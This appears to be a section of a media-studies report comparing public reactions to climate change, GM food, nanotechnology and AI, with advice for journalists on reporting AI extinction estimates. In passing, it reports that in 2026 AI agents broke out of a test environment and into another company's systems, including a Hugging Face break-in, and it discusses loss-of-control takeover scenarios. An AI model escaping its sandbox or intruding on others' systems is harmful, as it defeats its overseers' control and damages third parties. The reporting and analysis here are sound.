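| Dominant frame | Scientific uncertainty, with more catastrophe from 2006 | Progress, then Pandora's box and accountability | Progress, with a brief catastrophe frame in 2003 | Progress and business, with more risk from 2023 |
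| Volume and length | Heavy, for almost 40 years | Top national story for over a week in 1999 | Light, for about ten years | Light until 2014, very heavy from 2023 |
| Direct experience | Weather, which is hard to interpret | Ingredients that most people ate unknowingly | Products that few people recognized | More than a billion users |
| Triggering event | Drought and Senate testimony, 1988 | BSE and mixed soya, 1996 | None that spread | ChatGPT, 2022; break-ins and a resignation, 2026 |
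| Party cues | Weak in 1988, strong by 2010 | Mixed | Almost none | Recent and mixed |
| Later public knowledge | Wide awareness, but confusion about how far scientists agree | No test before and after | Very low | Hardly measured |
| Policy result | UN treaties, unstable American policy | GM ingredients withdrawn, EU approvals halted for years | Chemical safety rules extended | Unsettled, with some limits on data centers |

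### Catastrophe framing and backlash

Grey goo was the most extreme danger in the three older cases, so if catastrophe frames cause backlash, it should have caused a large one. Coverage of nanotechnology's risks also rose sixfold between 2000 and 2003 in both the *New York Times* and London's *Independent*, according to a count cited in *A Map of the Nanoworld*.

Many people working in nanotechnology worried that a film of Michael Crichton's *Prey* would turn the public against the field, according to research by Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science, summarized in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*. Rip concluded that they were imagining far more public fear than surveys found.

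The Conversation's *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI* describes public protests against nanotechnology and a bombing campaign by environmental extremists against its researchers. Unlike the hostility to GM food, this hostility did not spread to shoppers or voters.

British opponents of GM food were angry about several things that had little to do with mass death. *From Bio to Nano*, by Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues, draws on interviews with people who had helped to regulate GM crops before 1999. It lists the public's concerns as decisions already taken in private, loss of choice, unnaturalness and corporate control of food. The official committee was supposed to assess the safety of one crop at a time, so it had no way to deal with any of these concerns.

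The committee couldn't even assess the combined physical risks of GM crops. Its former chairman told Kearnes and colleagues that one insect-resistant crop on a small share of farmland would do little harm to birds, but the effect would be enormous if every farmer grew such crops. Ministers kept assuring people that GM food was safe, but many people wanted to know who had decided that they should eat it.

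Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. *Go Mobilize* puts more of the blame on newspapers, attributing much of the rise to hostile coverage and arguing that its tone mattered more than the number of stories. But people in all three countries also lived through BSE, the arrival of GM crops and the cloning of Dolly the sheep in those years. Because the countries' newspapers were so different, these shared events could explain the rise at least as well.

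A catastrophe frame is therefore not enough to cause a backlash. This conclusion is limited because few articles on nanotechnology mentioned grey goo even in 2003, and more coverage of it might have had more effect. The campaigning British newspapers also used the Pandora's box frame, which may have made people angrier than the accountability frame alone would have.

AI provides another check, because part of the public has already turned against it. According to Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI*, local opposition blocked or delayed 48 data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blames "doomers" and negative coverage for the hostility. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an AI industry leader who disagrees and attributes it to a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies and governments. Lehane and the industry leader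 both have an interest in the answer, since Lehane speaks for a company that wants less talk of doom and the industry leader has issued warnings himself.

The evidence favors distrust and cost as explanations for the opposition to AI. Public concern about extinction did not rise between 2023 and mid-2025, while residents near data centers had a more concrete grievance. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* cites a projection that household electricity rates in Virginia could rise by up to 25% by 2030. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says many Americans aren't convinced they will be among the winners from AI. People who expect to lose a job and pay more for power have reason to dislike the industry even if they have never heard a warning about extinction. But the warnings of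 2023 came before most of this opposition, so they may have contributed.

### Calm coverage and understanding

Reporters wrote calmly about nanotechnology for most of a decade, yet in 2009 more than a third of Americans had still heard nothing about it. Coverage of climate change was much more alarming, and far more people know about it. Calm coverage is therefore not enough by itself to build understanding. But this comparison doesn't show that alarming coverage teaches people more, because climate change also got many times as many stories.

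A fairer test would use a technology that received a lot of calm coverage. GM food in Britain before 1996 is close to such a case, and favorable opinion of it reversed within about three years. Nobody tested what people knew, but opinions based on a good understanding of the technology would probably have changed less.

AI before ChatGPT is a second example. Coverage was mostly optimistic, and by 2019 many British people knew roughly what AI was but did not have an accurate picture of its effects.

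Heavy coverage can also mislead. American newspapers wrote thousands of stories about global warming in the 1990s, many of them calm, and gave readers the false impression that scientists were evenly divided over its cause. The cases fit the idea that people need both repeated coverage and an accurate explanation of how a danger arises to understand it, and that tone matters less. But researchers asked different questions about each topic, so nobody can rank the four publics by how much they learned.

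### Party cues and the timing of polarization

Al Gore's film about climate change and the gloomier reporting that followed appeared during the decade when Republicans and Democrats moved apart. That timing is consistent with the claim that alarming coverage divides the parties. But the film was alarming and its narrator was a leading Democrat, so we can't use it to separate the effect of tone from the effect of party.

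According to Big Think, Merkley and Stecula found that Democratic messages in favor of climate science increased first and Republican skepticism followed. Changes in opinion did not predict later changes in the messages, which makes it less likely that politicians were simply following their voters.

A third factor, most obviously organized denial, could still have driven both. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula argue there is little evidence that industry misinformation reached the public directly. Many activists and researchers still consider the denial campaign the main cause.

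The other two older cases are also evidence against tone as the explanation for partisan division. Nanotechnology had a doomsday story, but the parties did not fight over it, and Republicans and Democrats rated its benefits almost identically. In Britain, newspapers on the left and the right campaigned against GM food, so readers of both saw alarming stories.

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) provide the best direct comparison between AI and climate change in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. Between 2023 and 2025, they surveyed nationally representative samples of American adults, using the same 13 items about climate scientists, AI scientists and scientists in general. They combined the answers, on matters such as trustworthiness, bias and unintended consequences, into a score from 1 to 5.

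Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did. For AI scientists, the gap was 0.48 points in February 2024 and 0.28 a year later. Political ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists but only 2% for AI scientists in 2025. Americans' views of AI scientists were less politically divided but more negative overall. AI scientists averaged 2.97 on trustworthiness, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists.

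YouGov's figures on extinction support the same conclusion. AI coverage had already become darker in 2023, when conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals. If tone caused polarization, a political gap should have opened soon afterward, but in Walter and colleagues' surveys it was small in 2024 and smaller in 2025. By September 2026 liberals were 17 points more worried than conservatives. This timing fits an explanation based on party cues, but nobody has counted politicians' messages about AI as Merkley and Stecula did for climate change.

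AI is still far from a settled party issue. In a September *New York Times*/Siena poll, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, complained that neither party was willing to take up public mistrust of AI companies before the midterms.

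*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from the same month, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. The parties differed much more on the president's AI policy. 86% of Democrats disapproved of it, while 40% of Republicans approved and 42% weren't sure. The results don't name the pollster, so the exact numbers call for some caution, but they suggest that many Republicans hadn't yet connected their views on AI with their views on Trump.

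Climate change once looked similar. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* describes how it changed from a "hard" issue, which seemed to require technical expertise, to an "easy" one, which people react to out of habit and loyalty. The same could happen to AI, whatever tone reporters take.

### Published comparisons with AI

Few researchers besides Walter and colleagues have measured AI and older technologies in the same way. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey for 2017 rated the risks and benefits of 12 emerging technologies. They gave AI and robotics the highest risk score and one of the highest benefit scores, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Serious AI Challenges That Require Our Attention*. Some people therefore saw AI as unusually dangerous several years before ChatGPT.

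An article in The Conversation reports a search of three leading American newspapers from 1980 to 2023 for "apocalypse" and "apocalyptic". The search found 9,380 articles that also mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. Nuclear war dominated until the end of the Cold War, and environmental fears dominated in the 2000s and 2010s. AI was practically absent until 2015, but in 2023 it overtook nuclear war for the first time. The search matched words regardless of how they were used, so the count would include an article dismissing the idea of an AI apocalypse.

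Graves-Sandriman compared British news about generative AI with news about big data and extended reality, which includes virtual reality. Reporters called all three revolutionary, but only AI "human-like". GM soya and sunscreen made with nanoparticles don't invite comparison with humans either. Readers may find it easier to imagine a human-like machine as an enemy, although the experiment on humanlike wording found little effect.

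*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likens AI to GM food and nanotechnology because the public has to trust experts to judge the risks. It notes that Americans with less confidence in nanotechnology business leaders also thought nanotechnology was riskier.

*Navigating the risks and benefits of AI* attributes nanotechnology's smoother path to early consultation with a wide range of people. It criticizes the White House and Congress for hearing mostly from AI executives and technical experts. One of its authors, Andrew Maynard, helped lead the work on nanotechnology's risks, so he is partly judging his own efforts.

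Predictions about AI based on GM food contradict each other. In 2018 the physicist Jim Al-Khalili saw "a real danger" of a backlash against AI like the one against GM food (City A.M., *Top scientist warns that artificial intelligence could suffer a ‘backlash’*). A 2026 GeekWire opinion piece predicts that people will get used to AI-written text as they got used to GM crops. It notes that herbicide-tolerant varieties covered 96% of American soybean acres by 2025, and that the share of Europeans concerned about GM ingredients in food fell from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019.

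The *GeekWire* argument fits the United States better than Europe. According to *Go Mobilize*, European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year by 2018, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. Europeans may have stopped worrying partly because they rarely encountered GM food. The argument is also about AI-written articles, not catastrophe. After 20 years, people can see that corn syrup hasn't harmed them, but they can't judge from years of using harmless chatbots whether a much more capable system would be safe.

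### Where AI differs

The heads of leading AI companies have warned that their own technology could cause human extinction. Scientists raised alarms about their own work in 1975, when the researchers who had learned to splice DNA met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety limits. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* applies that precedent to chatbots. But the researchers were not selling a product to the public at the time, and the companies that later sold GM seed insisted that it was safe.

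This weakens a lesson from GM food and climate change, that readers can judge a claim about danger partly by asking who profits from it. An oil company had an obvious interest in denying global warming. An AI company that talks about extinction could lose customers or gain investors, so a reader can't tell whether such talk helps or hurts the company.

More than a billion people use AI. Nanotechnology remained uncontroversial partly because few people noticed it, so we can learn little from its history about a product that people use at work and see their children using. British supermarkets dropped GM ingredients within months because shoppers gained almost nothing from them. Many people would miss chatbots, so the supermarkets' example applies less well to AI. *Go Mobilize* replies that a ban on training more powerful models wouldn't take away the ones people already have.

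Familiarity with AI hasn't made people more trusting so far. Walter and colleagues found no significant improvement in views of AI scientists between 2024 and 2025, although more Americans were using AI. Most users still depend on the news to learn about the risk of extinction from AI, almost as much as readers did to learn about grey goo.

AI's capabilities can change within months. The basic explanation of global warming that people read in 1988 is still correct, but a reader who learned in early 2022 that AI mostly didn't work very well would have been badly out of date by 2026. Because accurate knowledge of AI can become misleading, reporters can't rely as much on repeating the same facts to build lasting understanding. Explanations of why a system might pursue the wrong goal should stay accurate longer than descriptions of what the latest model can do.

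Rapid progress in AI also makes nanotechnology a poor precedent for how fear of AI might fade. Grey goo disappeared from the news partly because nobody built the machines it required. AI companies keep releasing more capable systems, and in 2026 some of them broke into real networks. Editors will probably keep having new reasons to cover the subject.

Experts disagree far more about the risk of extinction from AI than about the cause of global warming. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was a 5% chance, but some prominent researchers put it much higher and others close to zero. The lesson from climate coverage that quoting both sides misleads readers therefore applies less well to AI.

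The disagreement also means that communicators can't use the simplest message from climate communication, that scientists agree. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning from and about scientists* that messages about the consensus affect how people see climate scientists as well as climate change. The lesson about false balance still applies to narrower questions with a clear answer, such as whether AI models entered other companies' computers.

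AI matters more to governments than GM food did. European countries could ban GM crops without an international treaty or fear of falling behind a military rival. A contributor to *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that opponents of GM crops and nuclear power never faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. The contributor thinks policymakers see AI as something like the railroads, which no country could do without. Public anger about AI on the scale of the 1999 backlash against GM food might therefore change policy much less.

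### What four cases can show

Four cases are enough to disprove a claim that something always happens, but far too few to show what caused each outcome. Even if each of the nine variables in the table had only two possible values, those values could combine in 512 ways:

2^9 = 512

The four histories cover at most four of these combinations. GM food and nanotechnology differ in almost every row, so nearly any of those differences could explain why only GM food met a large backlash. The countries also differ. British national newspapers campaigned openly against GM food, while most of the American papers in these studies did not campaign on any of the four subjects.

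Scientists and officials also took more care with nanotechnology because they had watched the GM backlash, so that backlash may be one cause of the later calm. Kearnes and colleagues think comparing the two technologies directly probably has limited value, and prefer to use the GM dispute to examine how governments handle new technologies.

Filling in the table requires judgment. *Go Mobilize* dates the European halt on new GM approvals to 1999–2002, and GeekWire dates it to 1998–2004. Nanotechnology insiders said the public loved GM crops at first and then turned against them, but McCray (2013), in *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 2*, notes that critics attacked genetic engineering from the beginning. Newspapers were still favorable for years, so whether the early reaction was positive depends on whose reaction is counted.

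These cases became well known because they involved a large controversy or the fear of one. The comparison therefore leaves out new technologies that caused little comment and warnings that people heeded and then forgot. *Narratives for Nanotech* observes that people choose a story from the past according to what they already consider essential about the new technology. Reporters do this too. A study described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found that three newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Readers who start from nuclear weapons will expect treaties and arms races rather than the labels and boycotts they would expect if they started from GM food.

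Comparisons within one technology avoid some of these problems. Marks and colleagues compared coverage of medical and farming biotechnology in the same newspapers over the same 12 years, so differences between countries or editors can't explain why medicine got more favorable coverage. Researchers could similarly compare how one newspaper covers AI in medicine, AI in schools and the risk of extinction from AI, and then test what its readers know about each.

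## What this means for reporting and explaining AI catastrophe

Journalists had little professional guidance when they reported the extinction warnings of September 2026. In February, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI, 2026) had reviewed research on newsroom policies for new technologies and found that the policies stress principles but seldom offer practical advice. Much of the guidance also concerns how journalists use AI in their own work. For example, the Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) warns newsrooms about letting AI-generated mistakes slip into production.

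Journalism organizations had no consistent standards for covering AI as a subject, according to The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026). In March, the Reuters Institute held a conference panel on covering AI (*AI and the Future of News 2026*, 2026). A summary on another site, *What the 2026 AI and Future of News conference revealed* (2026), reports that panelists thought most coverage makes AI seem either alarming or inevitable, which discourages scrutiny. That warning is useful, but it doesn't help a reporter decide how to handle a claim such as "more than 10% within the next decade". In September, Linehan complained in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

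### When experts disagree

The communication researcher Sharon Dunwoody proposed a remedy for false balance in *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*, published in Nieman Reports in 2005. Dunwoody points out in *Let's change how we report truth in science journalism* (2014) that a reporter can quote a false claim accurately. Readers also tend to conclude from a balanced story that nobody knows the truth.

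In weight-of-evidence reporting, the journalist still quotes people accurately and includes more than one view, but also finds out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lie and tells readers. Dunwoody's example is a 2005 article in *Science* by Richard Kerr about the fear that melting ice could shut down the Atlantic "conveyor belt", a circulation of warm and cold water, and drastically chill Europe. Kerr included scientists who still considered this a major concern, but made clear that most specialists expected a slowdown rather than a collapse.

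This is harder to do for extinction from AI, because nobody has measured a consensus. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, describes a forecasting exercise from late 2022 in which 169 people, including AI experts and experienced forecasters, estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. In nearly every group, the answers ranged from 0% to about 75%. Specialists in existential risk gave the highest median, 4.75%, perhaps because people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to choose that field. So the "weight" of expert opinion depends on who counts as an expert. AI has also changed a lot since the exercise.

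A reporter can still apply Dunwoody's method to parts of the argument. In September Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, said that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better safeguards, and that most people could then die. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him. His warning has several steps, and an estimate of extinction through loss of control combines similar ones:

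chance of extinction = chance of superintelligence × chance of then losing control × chance that everyone then dies

Suppose one expert puts each of the three steps at 50%, which gives an overall probability of 12.5%. Another agrees about the last two steps but puts the first at 10%, which gives 2.5%. Their overall estimates differ fivefold, but they disagree only about whether anyone will build superintelligence in the period. A reporter who asks for their estimate at each step can explain that disagreement and look for evidence on it. The formula leaves out people using AI to make weapons, the other broad danger described in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

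### Reporting "more than 10%"

Shendruk argues that the public should stop trusting these numbers. She calls each one "a hunch with a percent sign", because there is no agreed method behind it and no record of past extinctions to calculate from. In her view, combining many experts' hunches doesn't help. She also quotes a survey of thousands of AI researchers that found signs that the researchers are not accurate forecasters.

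That is a good argument against printing the number by itself. But a reporter who leaves it out has to write that AI "could" kill everyone, which can mean a chance of one in a million or one in two. People also interpret words such as "likely" very differently. From Evan Hubinger's figure, readers learn how worried he is, which is news because of his position at Anthropic.

Readers can't compare his figure with others unless they know what each person was estimating. The table combines Shendruk's account of the 2022 exercise with estimates that Axios collected.

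| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI killing all humans | September 2036 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI causing human extinction | None reported |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | None reported |
| Existential-risk specialists, 2022 | 4.75% (median) | AI causing human extinction | 2100 |

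Amodei's figure looks like the most alarming, but a future can go very badly without anyone becoming extinct. The specialists' median looks like about half of Hubinger's estimate, but they were considering 78 years. If the risk were the same every year, their figure for any ten years would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0475)^(10/78) = 0.006, or about 0.6%

Hubinger's estimate is at least 16 times that. Few forecasters think the risk is constant, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how misleading a percentage can be without a date.

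In September, several writers gave the wrong date for Hubinger's estimate. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", while Jacob Coxon, whose resignation had prompted Hubinger's post, wrote "by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with three researchers, including Hubinger, warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". The Irish Times' headline, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), moved the date six years earlier. Even Shendruk, who quotes Hubinger correctly, then describes his figure as the chance by 2030. Writing "by 2036" would have prevented the mistake.

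Some journalists worry that readers will trust them less if they admit how uncertain a number is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people. Some participants read a bare statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others read the statistic with either a numerical range or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the first four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

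The fifth experiment used a live article on the BBC News website. Some of the 1,531 readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but didn't trust the number or the statisticians significantly less. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't make readers see the number as more uncertain. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, write that a growing body of research has found similar results.

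These were statistics about the present, with margins that statisticians had calculated. The spread from 0% to 75% is a range of opinions, and no experiment described here tested how readers react to one. The findings suggest that a reporter can be open about uncertainty without losing much trust, and that figures work better than a vague caution. Hiding uncertainty is also risky. Van der Bles warned in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* that people may react badly if they end up feeling misled. Someone who took Hubinger's estimate as a prediction of catastrophe may feel misled if none has happened by 2036, even though Hubinger thinks survival is more likely.

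### Speakers with something to gain

Journalists disagree about how far to trust people in the AI industry. The technology writer Jasmine Sun told The Objective that Amodei believes his own prediction that half of white-collar jobs will be lost, but that he may be wrong. Ed Zitron, another writer on the industry, replied that companies have an incentive to mislead reporters. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in AI makes people less reliable commentators on it. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, thinks the technology industry talked the press into spreading "doomsday gibberish".

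A warning is weaker evidence when the speaker stands to gain from it, but that doesn't make it false. Hou and colleagues weighed their results with the Bayes factor, which can also be applied to warnings. Suppose an executive has an 80% chance of issuing a warning if the danger is real, and a 70% chance if it isn't, because warnings impress investors. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these probabilities, about 1.14, so the warning should make listeners only slightly more confident that the danger is real. It would be evidence that AI is safe only if the executive were more likely to issue it when there was no danger, and wanting to impress investors doesn't make that so.

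Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). That makes it less likely that he was motivated by money and more likely that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong. Forlini also complains that Coxon supplied no documents and no specific examples of decisions that went wrong, which is more useful to a reporter than speculation about his motives. Another AI journalist pointed out that he hadn't revealed any non-public information about the companies.

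A reporter should therefore briefly mention the speaker's interest, say which way it would bias them, and then ask for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting anyone. The Irish Times' *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* (2026) calls "incurious scepticism" an inadequate response to AI, a criticism that applies to a reporter who stops at the speaker's motive. News organizations also have interests to disclose. The Associated Press has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, and The Objective notes that many newsrooms have similar partnerships.

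### Leading with an incident or a forecast

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. An incident like this is easier to report well than a forecast, because reporters can check what happened. Shendruk would like events that have already happened to get more attention, and points to the AI Incident Database, which lists more than 1,600 cases of harm or near harm.

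But an incident can mislead people about a larger danger. Some readers will take a break-in as proof that catastrophe is near, while others will think the problem is over once engineers fix the fault. The database depends on people submitting cases that are already public, so its count is rising partly because people are paying more attention. Past accidents are also weak evidence about a disaster that has never happened. An editor who waited for incidents could miss a danger that no smaller incidents precede.

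It seems best to lead with whatever is new. If the news is a forecast, an incident can illustrate one step of the argument behind it, as long as the reporter says which step. The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI agents can get out of a test environment and into another company's systems, but not that people would be unable to stop a more capable system.

### Including what can be done

After Coxon's post, an arts reporter asked Forlini in a group chat what she should do about "the impending AI apocalypse". The post gave her little guidance because Coxon had mainly addressed other AI researchers. But several proposals were available. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, mentions the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, and a call for a treaty from Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed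 a ban on superintelligence.

Reporters need to scrutinize a proposal as closely as the warning. For a treaty, readers need to know which countries would have to sign, how inspectors could detect cheating, and what its opponents say. A story that answers those questions can leave readers less hopeful than before. Reporters can also explain when the legislature will vote, and on what, but telling readers to call their senator in support of the treaty is campaigning.

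The evidence for including remedies comes mostly from health and climate messages, because researchers have not run the equivalent test on warnings about AI. A simpler reason to include remedies is that people can't judge a politician's position on AI without knowing the options. If experts say they have no solution, that belongs in the story too. For example, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to "solve alignment for superintelligence", which means making such a system reliably pursue the goals people intend.

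### A September story rewritten

The British radio station Gaydio reprinted a typical Sky News story about Hubinger's post, headlined "More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans' - Anthropic researcher". Its opening sentence began "There is a more than 10% chance" and identified the source only at the end, as "a top safety researcher at Anthropic". Other outlets used much the same headline, including CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). In the page title of *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026), an official "admits" the risk, as if it were an established fact.

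| Wording | What a reader may wrongly infer | What Hubinger wrote |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a more than 10% chance" | Somebody calculated the figure | "I personally think" |
| "AI" | Today's chatbots could do it | The risk from present models is low |
| "in the next decade" | By 2030 | By September 2036 |
| "at Anthropic" | The figure is the company's official estimate | The figure is his own |

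Sky's second sentence corrected the mistake about chatbots, but only for people who read that far. A reader could also assume that most experts would give a similar number. This version, about as long as the first few paragraphs of a news story, tries to prevent all five errors:

> **Future AI could kill everyone, says Anthropic researcher who puts risk above 10%**
>
> Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans by September 2036 above 10%. He considers current models low-risk but worries that AI will soon build smarter versions of itself. Experts differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting exercise, most groups' answers for 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75%, and no group's median reached 5%. Hubinger said Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has no plan yet for keeping such systems in line with human goals. Darren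 Jones, a former British minister, wants an international treaty, which would need support from countries competing to build AI.

The rewrite is less gripping than the original, and people who see only the headline still won't learn how far experts disagree. It also doesn't explain how smarter AI would kill anyone. Hubinger hadn't explained that either, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), so a reporter would have to ask him. Nobody has tested whether readers understand the rewrite better. Researchers could give people one version or the other and ask them, that day and a month later, whose estimate it was, which systems it covered and what date it referred to.

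### Between alarms

Newspapers no longer lack stories about AI. When ChatGPT came out, Cade Metz was, by his own account, essentially the only *New York Times* reporter covering the subject. By May 2026, The Irish Times (2026) seldom went a day without publishing a couple of articles on it, some by its work correspondent. It is harder to keep explaining catastrophic risk between news events such as resignations. Readers forget what one article taught them, and when nanotechnology stories appeared once without a follow-up, readers could not learn how the questions were settled.

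A standing beat would help with both problems. Dunwoody notes that years on a beat are a good predictor of how much a journalist knows. A specialist can also keep a list of promises and check whether they were kept. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would build more isolated test environments and restrict their internet access. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. A beat reporter could find out whether OpenAI kept its promise and what Anthropic did with its next model without waiting for a new cause for alarm.

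Specialists can become too close to the people they cover, which is Zitron's main worry. Sun thinks more technology reporters should live near the companies in San Francisco, while Metz recommends traveling to places such as Toronto and China, where people see AI differently. An AI beat costs money, and editors who cut their climate teams could cut it too. Specialists may also lose the story once it becomes big news, as they did in Britain when political reporters took over coverage of GM food. A specialist who briefs political reporters before that happens may do more good than one who writes only for the technology pages.

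### Informing people or managing them

Some journalists will object to all this advice because they think their job is to inform people, not to manage how people react. CJR's *Should the Press 'Run Toward' AI?* (2026) cites the principles of Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel's *The Elements of Journalism*, a standard text for young reporters. Under those principles, a journalist's first obligation is to the truth, and journalism is a discipline of verification. A reporter who picks facts for their effect on readers' mood is doing something closer to public relations.

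The objection is right about some of the advice campaigners give. An editor shouldn't leave extinction out of a story because stories about jobs get more people to sign petitions, or add a hopeful ending that the facts don't support. But the objection doesn't apply to the changes in the rewritten story. The American Scholar's *What's Wrong (and Right) with Science Journalism* gives reporters two tasks: to give readers enough information to judge how strong a claim is, and to explain how the news fits with what people already know. Hubinger's date, the spread of other estimates and his view of current models all help with those tasks, whether they frighten readers or calm them.

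Reporters also can't avoid choosing, since any opening sentence stresses some facts over others. They can check their choices by asking whether they would include the same kind of fact if it pushed readers the other way. An editor who cut the 10% to prevent panic would fail this check, and so would one who cut Hubinger's remark about present models to keep the story exciting.
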